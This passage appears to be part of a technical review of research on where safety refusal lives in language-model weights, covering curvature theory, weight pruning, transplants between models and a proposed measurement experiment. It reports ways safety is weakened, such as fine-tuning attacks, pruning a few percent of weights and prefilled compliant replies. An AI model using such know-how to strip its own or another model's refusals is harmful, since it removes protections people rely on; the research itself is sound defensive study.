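- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient $g$ has almost no component along those eigenvectors.
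- **Curvature coupling.** The vector $Hg$ does have a component along them. With $P$ as the projection onto the leading eigenvectors, $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|$ is at least some positive number $\gamma$.

They treat gradient descent as continuous motion, $d\theta/dt=-g(\theta)$. Differentiating once more gives an acceleration of $Hg$ at the start, so after a short time $t$

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg.$$

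The first term has almost no component along the safety directions. The second term moves the weights along those directions by an amount proportional to $t^2$. Safety loss grows with the square of that displacement, so it is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$, a bound called the fourth-power law.

In an example with two weights, $u$ and $v$, the fine-tuning loss is $-u+uv$ and the safety loss is $50v^2$. Starting from $u=v=0$, fine-tuning changes only $u$ at first. As $u$ grows, the term $uv$ causes $v$ to decrease, reaching about $-t^2/2$ after fine-tuning for time $t$. The safety loss is then about $12.5t^4$, which is 0.00125 at $t=0.1$, 0.02 at $t=0.2$ and 0.32 at $t=0.4$. Each doubling of the time multiplies the safety loss by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden collapse.

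The result covers only a short period of continuous gradient descent, without the momentum and random batches of ordinary training. The main version assumes that the model starts by giving exactly the desired replies, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on the safety loss near the starting weights. If the initial gradient has even a small component along a safety direction, that component dominates at first, making the loss grow as $t^2$. In the example, an initial push of 0.01 on $v$ would matter more than the bending until about $t=0.02$.

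The proof also has a gap, because its approximation to the safety loss omits terms that can be as large as $t^3$, which is more than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The omitted terms matter if the safety loss in the example is changed to $50(v+u^2/2)^2$. Its curvature at the start is the same and all three conditions still hold, but the low-loss valley now bends the same way as the fine-tuning path. So the safety loss at $t=0.4$ is about 0.0005 instead of 0.32, and it grows as $t^8$.

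An appendix covers the case where safety directions rotate as the weights move. The fourth-power law then holds only if the coupling is stronger than the rotation, and the modified example does not meet this condition. The law is therefore a possible mechanism, but it does not follow from the three conditions alone.

Springer and colleagues did not test it directly. They measured neither the coupling nor the growth of safety loss over time, and they say the second-order calculation requires too much compute. But computing $Hg$ takes only one Hessian-vector product, so estimating the coupling on a small set of prompts may be feasible.

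Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence that fine-tuning can damage safety even without pushing a model directly toward harmful behavior. They fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Attack success reached 53 to 55 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. With a second selection method, it reached 62 to 71 percent. The theory predicts some damage like this, but the conflict was low rather than zero, so a first-order effect could also explain the results.

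### Concentration and absolute size

Springer and colleagues describe safety as lying in a sharp subspace, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattens it. These claims are compatible because one is mainly about how curvature is distributed and the other about how large it is. Dividing every eigenvalue by 100 changes the size but not the distribution:

| | Eigenvalues | Share of the largest | Cost of a unit step along the stiffest direction |
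|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100, 10, 1 | 0.90 | 50 |
| After | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

Both landscapes have one dominant direction, but a step along it raises the loss 100 times less in the second. If the fourth-power law holds, the same fine-tuning path would take only $100^{1/4}\approx3.2$ times as long to reach a given safety loss in the second landscape, so the 100-fold reduction gives less protection than it seems to.

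The evidence for concentration is limited in both studies. Springer and colleagues computed their Fisher matrices from 100 safe replies, and the eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix they examined. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of the low rank comes from the sample size. Guo and colleagues' shares are for the chat model before the extra safety training, so it is unclear whether the curvature was still concentrated after it had shrunk.

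### Predicting the damage from local curvature

Curvature at the starting weights does not appear to determine how much fine-tuning damages safety. Extra safety training lowered Llama's largest eigenvalues for refusals about 100-fold, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised attack success by 59.6 points, compared with 69.2 points for the original chat model. In Qwen, attack success rose more in the safety-trained version (67.5 points) than in the original (56.3 points). The fine-tuning updates may have differed between versions, but the change in Llama's curvature did not produce a change in behavior of anything like the same size.

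Including the direction of the update should improve the prediction. Springer and colleagues do this by computing $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, which they call the overlap score, where $\Delta$ is their compressed update and $F$ comes from the model before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another language model rate the replies to 520 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5.

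| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Three ordinary datasets | 2.15–3.42 | 2.07–3.63 | 1.38–1.77 | 1.10–1.31 |
| Three datasets chosen to weaken safety without openly harmful content | 3.68–3.86 | 3.15–3.94 | 3.65–3.82 | 1.18–4.71 |
| One openly harmful dataset | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

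When they trained all the weights, the overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage, though one dataset in the third row was an exception, possibly because of the compression error. An ordinary dataset raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 to 3.86 of the third row, so the dataset categories are only a rough guide to damage.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that either LoRA adds new dominant directions, which makes the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or second-order effects matter more.

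The overlap score has two further weaknesses as a predictor. It can only be computed from the final weight change, so it can be used to flag a model before safety testing but not before fine-tuning. It is also not divided by the squared length of the update, so a dataset that moves the weights farther gets a higher score even if the direction of the update is no worse. Comparing the score with update length alone would show whether the Fisher matrix improves the prediction.

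Measurements during fine-tuning suggest another limit. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a Qwen3-8B model while it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. They had already found a "danger direction", the weight change produced by training on harmful replies, and checked that moving along it made the model less safe. Early in the harmless fine-tuning, the weights moved quickly along this direction, from 0 to 6.0 in the study's units, but the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0.

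Most of the damage therefore came after most of the early movement. Curvature at the starting weights might describe the mild decline but miss the collapse, especially because the quadratic approximation is poor for confident refusals.

The timing also doesn't fit Springer and colleagues' mechanism well. In their theory, movement along safety directions starts slowly and accelerates, while here it was fastest at the start. The comparison is loose because the danger direction need not be a leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix.

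### The landscape for harmful text

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found that the loss landscape for harmful content hardly changed during fine-tuning. They computed each example's loss in six models before and after fine-tuning on general instructions. The correlation between the two sets of losses was between 0.77 and 0.995 for the 330 HEx-PHI examples, and between −0.06 and 0.55 for general and task-related text.

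They also moved the weights of Llama-3 8B along two directions and computed the loss on a 20-by-20 grid, using 32 examples. They compared the pattern of curvature across the grid before and after fine-tuning, and defined the structural difference as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. This difference was 1.46 percent for harmful content and 20.37 percent for general text. With LoRA, it was 12.79 percent for harmful content and 71.98 percent for general text.

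Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves safety behavior but moves it to less influential parts of weight space. The measurements support a narrower claim, because the loss measures how well the model predicts harmful text, not how likely it is to refuse. Fine-tuning on general instructions may simply have had little effect on those predictions. Yet harmful replies rose from 1.4 to 25.5 percent of replies in Llama-3.1 8B and from 0 to 24.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, so a model can refuse far less often while its loss landscape on harmful text stays nearly unchanged.

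The result is consistent with the 11.2-fold sharpening that Guo and colleagues found. A correlation does not depend on scale, so a landscape that became 11 times steeper everywhere would have a structural difference of zero. Two directions also cover very little of a space with billions of dimensions.

Bach and colleagues used curvature to repair the fine-tuned models. Their update is

$$\Delta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},$$

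where $L_{\text{harmful}}$ is the loss on harmful text and $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the Hessian on data whose performance they want to keep. The update makes harmful text less likely while mostly avoiding directions that are stiff for the retained data. This is closely related to the contrast between Fisher matrices. If harmful data supplied only a single gradient, the generalized eigenvector would point along the same line, apart from the small constant added to the denominator. In practice, the researchers approximated the inverse Hessian from a short history of gradients on both kinds of data and changed only the LoRA weights.

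Three rounds of updates lowered the harmful response rate to 3.0 percent in Llama-3.1 8B and 1.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on mathematics and other tests stayed close to the original models' scores. Qwen also kept refusing under larger random weight changes than it did after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The repair was weaker when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. Attack success on Llama-3.1 8B fell only from 78.4 to 63.0 percent, still above the original model's 47.4 percent.

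These results show that a curvature-based update can restore much of a model's refusal with little loss of other abilities. They provide less evidence that curvature itself helps, because the comparison with a gradient-only method shows the two methods' paths through weight space, not their harmful response rates. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with ten examples and no curvature information, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the method found the weights refusal originally depended on.

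## Whether the located weights are the ones refusal depends on

A method can single out a set of weights on harmful prompts even if the model doesn't refuse because of them. It helps to separate three claims about a weight direction:

- **It is stiff on harmful prompts.** A small step along it changes the model's predictions there.
- **Refusal depends on it.** A large enough step along it makes the model stop refusing.
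- **Only refusal depends on it.** That step leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

Changing the weights along a stiff direction may alter only the wording of refusals, and changing them along a direction that stops refusals may also garble all other text. Refusal can also depend on directions that are not stiff, for example when a model refuses very confidently or has redundant heads like those in Pythia-1B.

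### Ablation, perturbation and transplant

Ablation tests whether the model still refuses without a component. A small perturbation to the component tests how quickly refusal weakens, which is what curvature and LLC estimates measure. A transplant tests whether the component's weights are enough to make a model refuse, by copying them from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training.

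These tests can disagree even when they all work perfectly. Suppose two components have strengths $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 in the safety-trained model and 0 in the other. A model refuses when the log-odds of refusal, $z$, are positive.

| Test on the first component | Both components needed: $z=10ab-5$ | Either one enough: $z=10(a+b-ab)-5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate it | Refusal stops | Refusal continues |
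| Reduce its strength by 0.1 | Log-odds fall from 5 to 4 | Log-odds stay at 5 |
| Transplant it alone | The other model still complies | The other model refuses |

If the model needs both components, ablation and perturbation detect the first one, but a transplant does not. If either component is enough, only the transplant detects the first one.

A transplant can also only test weights that differ between the two models. If ordinary training has already taught a model to recognize dangerous requests, safety training may only connect that recognition to a refusal. Ablating the weights that do the recognizing could then stop refusals, but transplanting them would change nothing because they are the same in both models.

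### Stability across prompt sets

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) largely began the search for safety-critical weights. As Springer and colleagues recount, removing about 3 percent of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, made its safety behavior collapse. Several other methods for locating such weights followed, usually tested on a single set of harmful prompts.

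Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four of these methods find the same weights when the prompts change. They ran each method on ten prompt sets and calculated the overlap as the number of units that all ten runs selected divided by the number that at least one run selected, so complete agreement gives 1. They then removed the units that the same method identified as important for ordinary instructions and calculated the overlap again.

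| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap after removing units important for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Individual weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Individual weights, by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights of a LoRA addition | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

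The ranges cover different models and, for the first two rows, different cutoffs. Li and colleagues count SNIP and Wanda as one method with two scores. The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects a run of consecutive layers. Harmful and harmless requests separated at similar depths in all ten prompt sets, but the researchers could not reproduce the step that sets the exact boundaries.

They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region, but the overlaps are far above chance. Two random sets that each contain 1 percent of the weights have an overlap of about 0.005, because they share 0.01 percent of all weights and together cover 1.99 percent. For ten such sets, the overlap is about $10^{-19}$. The lowest overlap in the table is 0.01, for NLSR on a Mistral model before removing anything. NLSR selects 20 percent of the weights, which makes chance overlap more likely, but 0.01 is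 still tens of thousands of times the chance level for that method.

A ten-way overlap can also be low when the sets mostly agree. Suppose every set has the same size, a fraction $c$ of each is common to all ten, and no other weight appears in more than one set. The overlap is then

$$\frac{c}{c+10(1-c)}.$$

This equals 0.29 when $c$ is about 0.80. SNIP's overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat is 0.29 when each set contains the top 1 percent of weights, so each set could share as much as 80 percent of its weights with all the others.

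Random sets are a weak comparison, though, because some weights score highly on any data. For a weight $w$ and an example's loss $\ell$, the SNIP score is the size of $w\,\partial\ell/\partial w$, a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if $w were set to zero. A large weight therefore tends to score highly whatever the prompts are about. The mean square of this score is $w^2$ times the weight's diagonal entry in the empirical Fisher matrix, so SNIP is closely related to measuring curvature for individual weights.

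Removing the weights that matter for ordinary tasks addresses part of this problem. In the Llama-2 example, removing the top 2 percent of weights for ordinary tasks reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. The overlap would have stayed the same if those weights had been spread evenly among the selected ones. A drop this large means the removal must have eliminated nearly half of the weights common to all ten sets. Much of the overlap between prompt sets therefore came from weights that matter generally.

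The selected weights also depend on which prompts are used. Nine of the ten sets were samples from a single collection, and the tenth was the set used in the method's original paper. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding one of the nine samples last lowered the overlap by 3.3 percent, while adding the original set last lowered it by 23.7 percent. When each set covered only one type of harm, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for types with more similar prompts. The correlations were between 0.51 and 0.77, but they came from only ten pairs of harm types.

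### Overlapping weights and overlapping directions

Comparing individual weights can greatly understate how well two measurements agree about a direction. Suppose refusal depends equally on a million weights, so the direction's true entries are all 1, and two prompt sets each give an estimate with independent errors of about 0.1 per entry. The cosine similarity of the two estimated directions is 0.99. But the top 1 percent of entries in each estimate are the ones with the largest positive errors, so the two selections overlap only at the chance level of 0.005.

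Two directions can also involve exactly the same weights and be perpendicular, as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are. NLSR has a further ambiguity because LoRA stores the update it adds to the weights as a product of two smaller matrices, $BA$. For any invertible matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ gives the same product with different entries, so two runs could learn the same change to the model but differ in which LoRA weights are large.

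A study of harmful prompts should therefore compare the spans of the leading Fisher eigenvectors from different prompt sets, as well as any lists of important weights.

### Directions shared by helpful and harmful training

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared directions instead of individual weights in five Llama and Qwen models. For each model they computed the alignment update, the difference between the aligned weights and the base weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems to get a helpful update and, separately, on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful replies to get a harmful update.

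They used singular value decomposition to write each weight matrix's update as a sum of patterns $uv^{\top}$, ordered by size. In each pattern, $v$ is a direction in the matrix's input and $u$ is a direction in its output. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the leading output directions of two updates, their overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions and the numerator is the sum of the squared dot products. With 100 directions from each update in 4,096 dimensions, chance gives an overlap of about 0.024.

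Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the helpful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues had reasoned that if a distinct safety subspace existed, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because they change safety in opposite ways. In models they had trained only for safety, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most.

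The training setup may explain part of the first result. The helpful and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same optimizer settings, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training. This difference less easily explains the result for the safety-only models, because the researchers trained those themselves.

The overlap also ignores the input directions. Two updates $uv_1^{\top}$ and $uv_2^{\top}$ have an overlap of 1 because they share the output direction $u$, but if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular, the updates are perpendicular in weight space. One could take effect only on harmful requests and the other only on mathematics problems. The result is therefore evidence that helpful and harmful training change similar outputs, and weaker evidence that they change the same weight directions.

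Another experiment kept only part of each fine-tuning update. If the leading directions of the alignment update were specific to safety, keeping them should have mattered for the harmful update and made little difference for the helpful one. They made both updates more effective than an equal number of randomly chosen directions did, and the researchers conclude that the leading directions drive general learning. Their results for Llama-2 7B suggest a difference of degree:

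| Part of the update kept | Share of the gain in mathematics accuracy | Share of the rise in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading half of the alignment directions | 60% | 52% |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 50% | 21% |

Choosing the leading directions mattered much more for harmfulness than for mathematics. This pattern was weaker in three of the other four aligned models and reversed in the fourth. The mathematics shares are rough because they come from accuracies rounded to two decimal places.

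The researchers also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the leading alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together, so removing these directions does not selectively filter out the effects of the harmful data.

All these subspaces rank directions by how far training moved the weights along them, which can differ from how strongly they affect refusal. A long step along a sloppy direction would rank above a short step along a stiff one. Comparing the Fisher matrix for harmful prompts with the one for other text could find a direction that this analysis misses.

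### Moving refusal between models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested directly whether particular weights can make a model refuse. They copied weights from the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a matching model without that training, and did the same with a pair of models based on Llama-3.1-8B.

The largest test used the first pair of models and 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. It also used 100 harmless prompts, chosen in a similar way, to measure how much mistaken refusal the transplant carried over.

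| Transplanted weights | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention heads | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward (MLP) blocks | 61 | 33 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Refusal transferred mainly through the feed-forward blocks, and smaller tests on both pairs gave the same result. However, the researchers did not control for the number of weights. In the architecture used for the larger test, the feed-forward blocks have about seven times as many weights as the attention heads and transferred about eight times as many refusals, so the result doesn't show that a typical feed-forward weight matters more for refusal than a typical attention weight.

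The attention and feed-forward transplants restored at most 69 refusals between them, so at least 31 of the 100 harmful prompts needed weights of both kinds. Transplanting the second half of the layers produced about six correct refusals for each mistaken one, while transplanting all the feed-forward blocks produced fewer than two. Correct and mistaken refusals can therefore be separated at least partly.

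Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward blocks into groups of four layers. The group from layers 8–11 transferred the most refusals on its own, 13 of 100. The group from layers 16–19 transferred at most seven alone, but adding it to the first group raised the total from 13 to 29. Further groups, chosen one at a time for the largest gain, raised the total to 64 with six groups, and the seventh lowered it to 61. The combined effect of several groups therefore can't be found by adding up their separate effects.

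The researchers describe refusal as concentrated in layers 8–11, partly because their search chose that group first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. This evidence is less convincing for the Llama pair, where no single group transferred more than two refusals out of 30. On one benchmark, no group transferred any refusals, so the search used other safe replies to break the tie. Transplanting all eight groups produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals on the three benchmarks, so most of the effect in this pair depended on several groups together.

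Restoring refusal shows that the transplanted weights are enough to produce it when combined with the rest of the receiving model. Like Guo and colleagues' copying of late-layer activations, it does not show where the decision to refuse originates.

### The case for a compact mechanism

The strongest evidence that a small set of weights can control safety behavior concerns harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model produce such answers, excluding those important for ordinary instructions. Setting 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all weights to zero (about 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-weight model) greatly reduced harmful answers under several attacks. Most general abilities changed little, and instruction following dropped the most.

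Neither removing the next-ranked weights nor removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices had the same effect. Removing weights found using one type of harm also reduced harmful answers about other types. The sets for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but their overlap with the weights for trivia questions was close to zero. The trivia set is a better comparison than random sets because any weights that score highly on all data should have raised the overlap with trivia too.

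The pruned models also refused more often, including on some harmless questions about finance. To check whether the extra refusals were the whole explanation, Orgad and colleagues separately disabled refusal. The models then often answered harmful requests with incoherent text, so pruning had damaged their ability to give harmful answers.

Refusal and the ability to give harmful answers depended on largely different weights, and removing the weights for either left the other intact. A data-restricted LLC would therefore probably involve different weights depending on whether the targets are refusals or harmful answers, even with the same prompts. Orgad and colleagues also located refusal in a short run of consecutive layers, while the weights for harmful answers were more spread out.

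These results show that the located weights are necessary, in the sense that harmful answers decline without them, but not that they form a complete mechanism. The researchers note that a model reduced to those weights alone collapses. There may be more than one suitable set. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weights they selected overlapped by only 0.02 percent with those selected by Wei and colleagues' method. The older method selected more weights, which limits the possible overlap. For example, if one set is 1,000 times larger than another, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1 percent, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

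*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that training only 0.46 to 0.71 percent of the weights, chosen because they matter for safety in several languages, gave the lowest attack success rates on a multilingual benchmark for all three models tested. This worked better than training all the weights identified as safety-related. The result is some evidence about refusal, but strengthening refusal by training a few weights does not imply that the model's existing refusals depended on them.

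### The case for entanglement

Li and colleagues found less overlap after removing generally important weights, which suggests that safety and ordinary abilities share many weights. Ponkshe and colleagues' failure to remove harmfulness without losing mathematics accuracy also suggests this, as do the mistaken refusals that came with the feed-forward transplants.

Experiments that freeze supposed safety weights during fine-tuning have given conflicting results. Li and colleagues report that two studies preserved safety this way, while Wei and colleagues found that freezing did not prevent fine-tuning attacks. One possibility is that the frozen weights were necessary for refusal but other weights could still change and override them.

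The two cases may be compatible, because individual weights can be entangled even when directions are not. Suppose the loss on ordinary text rises by $100(w_1+w_2)^2$ and the loss on harmful prompts rises by $100(w_1-w_2)^2$. Each weight on its own affects both losses equally, so dropping the weights that matter for ordinary text from the list of safety weights would drop both. But raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes only the loss on harmful prompts. Comparing the two Fisher matrices would therefore separate the directions perfectly, even though the weights would look completely entangled in a search over individual weights.

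### What each case predicts

A third possibility is that refusal depends on a great many directions of its own. The table shows the results expected in each case from a data-restricted measure that compares harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, if the measurements work well and use the model's decision to refuse as the target.

| | Curvature on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones | Rise in LLC when harmful prompts join the harmless data | Directions found with new harmful prompts |
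|---|---|---|---|
| Compact mechanism | Much higher in a few directions | Small, and soon levels off as prompts are added | Mostly the same |
| Entanglement | Similar in all stiff directions | Close to zero | Mostly directions that harmless prompts also constrain |
| Refusal spread over many directions of its own | Higher in many directions | Large, and keeps growing as prompts are added | Often different |

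LLC estimates alone could identify the third case, but the first two would be hard to tell apart this way because a few extra directions change the LLC by less than its likely sampling error. The curvature ratios would differ much more between those two cases.

Even a high ratio would support only the first of the three claims. Testing the other two requires changing the weights enough to see whether the model stops refusing and what else it loses.

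## An experiment that would answer the question directly

No published study appears to have computed a data-restricted LLC on harmful prompts in a safety-trained language model. The nearest work, Muhamed and Smith's *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used restricted LLCs to study unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, and found changes that differed from layer to layer. Unlearning differs from refusal, because a model can refuse a request and still have the knowledge to answer it.

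The reward-model study by Wang and colleagues used suitable prompts, 284 that a model should refuse and 157 that only sound alarming. It estimated how changes in the training data would affect the losses on these prompts, but reported no LLC for either set. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists applying such methods to alignment-relevant behavior in language models as future work.

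Nobody has run the experiment proposed here. It would test whether the components that look stiff on some harmful prompts are also the ones where small weight changes alter refusal on other harmful prompts.

### Models and prompts

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, are a reasonable pair because their weights are open and earlier curvature studies used them. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block with about 42 million weights and a feed-forward block with about 176 million. The experiment would treat these 64 blocks as the components. Single attention heads would be awkward to use because groups of four heads share some of their weights.

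The base model is an imperfect control because it also refuses some harmful prompts. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that base models refused between 15 and 48 percent of harmful queries. The researchers should therefore use only harmful prompts that the Instruct model refuses and the base model answers, and give both models the prompts in the same format.

| Prompt set | Size per repeat | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
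| Harmful prompts that the model refuses | 200 to measure, 200 held out | Main measurement |
| Harmless prompts matched in topic and wording | 200 to measure, 200 held out | Separates refusal from subject matter and format |
| Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses | 200 to measure | Separates refusing from responding to harmful content |
| General text | 200 passages to measure, 50 for checks | Average-data baseline |
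| Harmful prompts from an unseen category | 200, for the test only | Shows whether the result carries over |

A component might look important on harmful prompts only because it helps produce the stock wording of refusals. The wrongly refused prompts help check for this, since they get similar wording but contain nothing harmful.

Harmless prompts that the model refuses will also be the hardest to collect. If the model wrongly refuses 5 percent of candidate prompts, finding 200 takes about 4,000 candidates. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* suggests that harmful training queries with the harmful cues removed would be a good source. Safety-trained models often refused these harmless remainders, but did so less as the wording moved further from the original query. Rewordings of the same request could therefore supply both a refused prompt and a matched prompt that the model answers.

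A single forward pass gives the probability that a reply starts with a refusal token, which is enough to screen candidates. The researchers would then generate full replies and apply the rule from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. A reply counts as a coherent refusal if its first 400 characters match a fixed list of refusal phrases and its perplexity under the original model is below 50. (Perplexity is high for garbled text.)

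The model's confidence also needs to be similar on the two sets, because the curvature of the decision loss contains the factor $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of refusal. This factor is 0.0196 at both $P=0.98$ and $P=0.02$, so a harmful prompt that the model refuses 98 percent of the time should be paired with a harmless one that it refuses about 2 percent of the time.

### The loss

The loss would be the KL divergence from the model's own predictions rather than a loss on recorded targets. When Ji and colleagues ran SGLD at standard settings with the correct closing brackets as targets, the sampler in effect fine-tuned the model on the task, which made the estimate negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions.

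The full KL divergence on the first token of the reply splits exactly into a part for the decision and a part for the wording:

$$K_{\text{full}}=K_{\text{decision}}+P^*K_{\text{refusal tokens}}+(1-P^*)K_{\text{other tokens}}.$$

Here $P^*$ is the original probability of refusal, and the last two divergences compare probabilities only within each group of tokens. One forward pass gives all the terms.

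The split helps in choosing a control. If a component shifts the odds of refusal on every prompt, comparing $K_{\text{decision}}$ on harmful and harmless prompts would cancel its effect, even though the component matters for refusal. The main score should therefore be the LLC estimate for $K_{\text{decision}}$ on refused harmful prompts. The control should be the wording part on matched harmless prompts, which would measure how much the same weight changes disturb everything else.

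### Drawing the weight changes

For each component, the researchers would first compute the gradient $g_x$ of the log-odds of refusal on each of the 200 prompts in a set. The Fisher matrix for the decision loss is

$$F=\frac1{200}\sum_x P_x(1-P_x)\,g_xg_x^{\top}.$$

A 200-by-200 matrix of dot products gives every nonzero eigenvalue. This calculation is simpler than the one for Pythia-1B, where the loss covered the whole vocabulary at thousands of positions.

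The gradients also make it easy to sample. Let $v_i$ and $\mu_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $F$, and measure each weight in units of the typical weight size in its matrix. The steps for one draw are:

1. Draw random noise of size $r$ for every weight in the component.
2. Shrink the part of the noise along each $v_i$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}$, where $\tau$ is the inverse temperature. This gives an exact draw from the localized posterior of the quadratic loss.
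3. Evaluate the true loss $K$ and the quadratic loss $Q$ for this weight change and for its opposite.
4. Discard the draw if it leaves the prediction-preserving region, using Ji and colleagues' limits on both the prompts and the general text.
5. Weight each remaining draw by $e^{-\tau(K-Q)}$ to correct for the difference between the two losses.

The weighted average of $\tau K$ is the LLC estimate, and the unweighted average of $\tau Q$ is the Fisher count. Because both come from the same draws, comparing them cancels much of the sampling noise. The correction in step 5 fails if a few draws receive nearly all the weight. Ji and colleagues required an effective sample of at least 100 out of 128 pairs, which corresponds to 50 out of the 64 pairs proposed here. If a component's effective sample is smaller than that, a Metropolis sampler can replace the weighting, but it takes more compute.

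A radius of $r=0.05$ is a sensible starting point. In Pythia-1B, every draw at that radius stayed inside the region for 98.3 percent of the component and checkpoint combinations. The experiment would use $\tau r^2$ values of 10, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so that the measurements range from total curvature to a count of stiff directions.

LLC estimates would be less reliable for single directions than for components. In a small network, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found that SGLD estimates of the restricted LLC converged for the whole model and for blocks of weights, but not for individual directions. The proposed experiment therefore uses the LLC to rank components and uses Fisher eigenvectors for directions within them.

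### Why the LLC could differ from the Fisher count

Within the region, the two measures were almost identical in Pythia-1B. The LLC has a better chance of differing from the other measure on refusal, because the decision loss is far from quadratic when the model is confident. If the model refuses a prompt 98 percent of the time, lowering the log-odds of refusal by 1.17 reduces this to about 94 percent and gives a KL divergence of 0.020. Raising the log-odds by the same amount gives 0.0095. The average of the two is 0.0147, about 10 percent higher than the quadratic approximation of 0.0134.

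However, if a difference of 10 percent raises every component's estimate by a similar proportion, the LLC and the Fisher count will still rank the components in the same order.

By the same numbers, the experiment would weaken refusal only slightly. If every prompt responded equally, a change at the edge of the region would leave the model refusing about 94 percent of the time, but the log-odds would move enough to measure precisely. The experiment also pairs every change with an equal and opposite one, and it never searches for changes that make the model comply. The researchers could publish the scores for components without publishing the directions.

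### The test

The researchers would fix the prompts, refusal tokens, weight units, radii and temperatures before seeing any results. The radius and temperature may matter less than the weight units. In Pythia-1B, doubling or halving the radius or temperature barely changed the ranking of 18 components, with rank correlations of at least 0.975.

For the test, they would draw new random changes to each component, without the shrinking in step 2, and measure the change in refusal on the unseen category. If $z_x(u)$ is the log-odds of refusal on prompt $x$ after weight change $u$, the outcome for component $c$ is

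$$Y_c=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{u,x}\big[(z_x(u)-z_x(0))^2\big]}.$$

A useful check is the refusal–compliance margin of Guo and colleagues, which is the highest score among refusal tokens minus the highest score among compliance tokens. Generating full replies for a sample of the draws would show whether the first token still predicts refusal well.

The main result would be the rank correlation between $Y_c$ and each of three scores across the 64 components:

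- the LLC estimate on refused harmful prompts, at $\tau r^2=10{,}000$
- Fisher curvature on the same harmful prompts, both as a trace and as the count at that temperature
- Fisher curvature on general text

Fisher curvature on harmful prompts is the hardest baseline to beat. For very small changes, the Fisher trace should predict $Y_c$ almost by construction, because both average the squared gradient of the log-odds and differ only in the prompts and the weighting by confidence. The test should use $r=0.1$ as well as $r=0.05$, since the LLC could add more information at the larger radius.

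The LLC would count as better if its correlation at $r=0.1$ were at least 0.1 higher than each baseline's and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero. With 64 components, a single rank correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.09. The difference between the correlations of two similar rankings has a smaller standard error, provided the researchers resample the same components and prompts for both.

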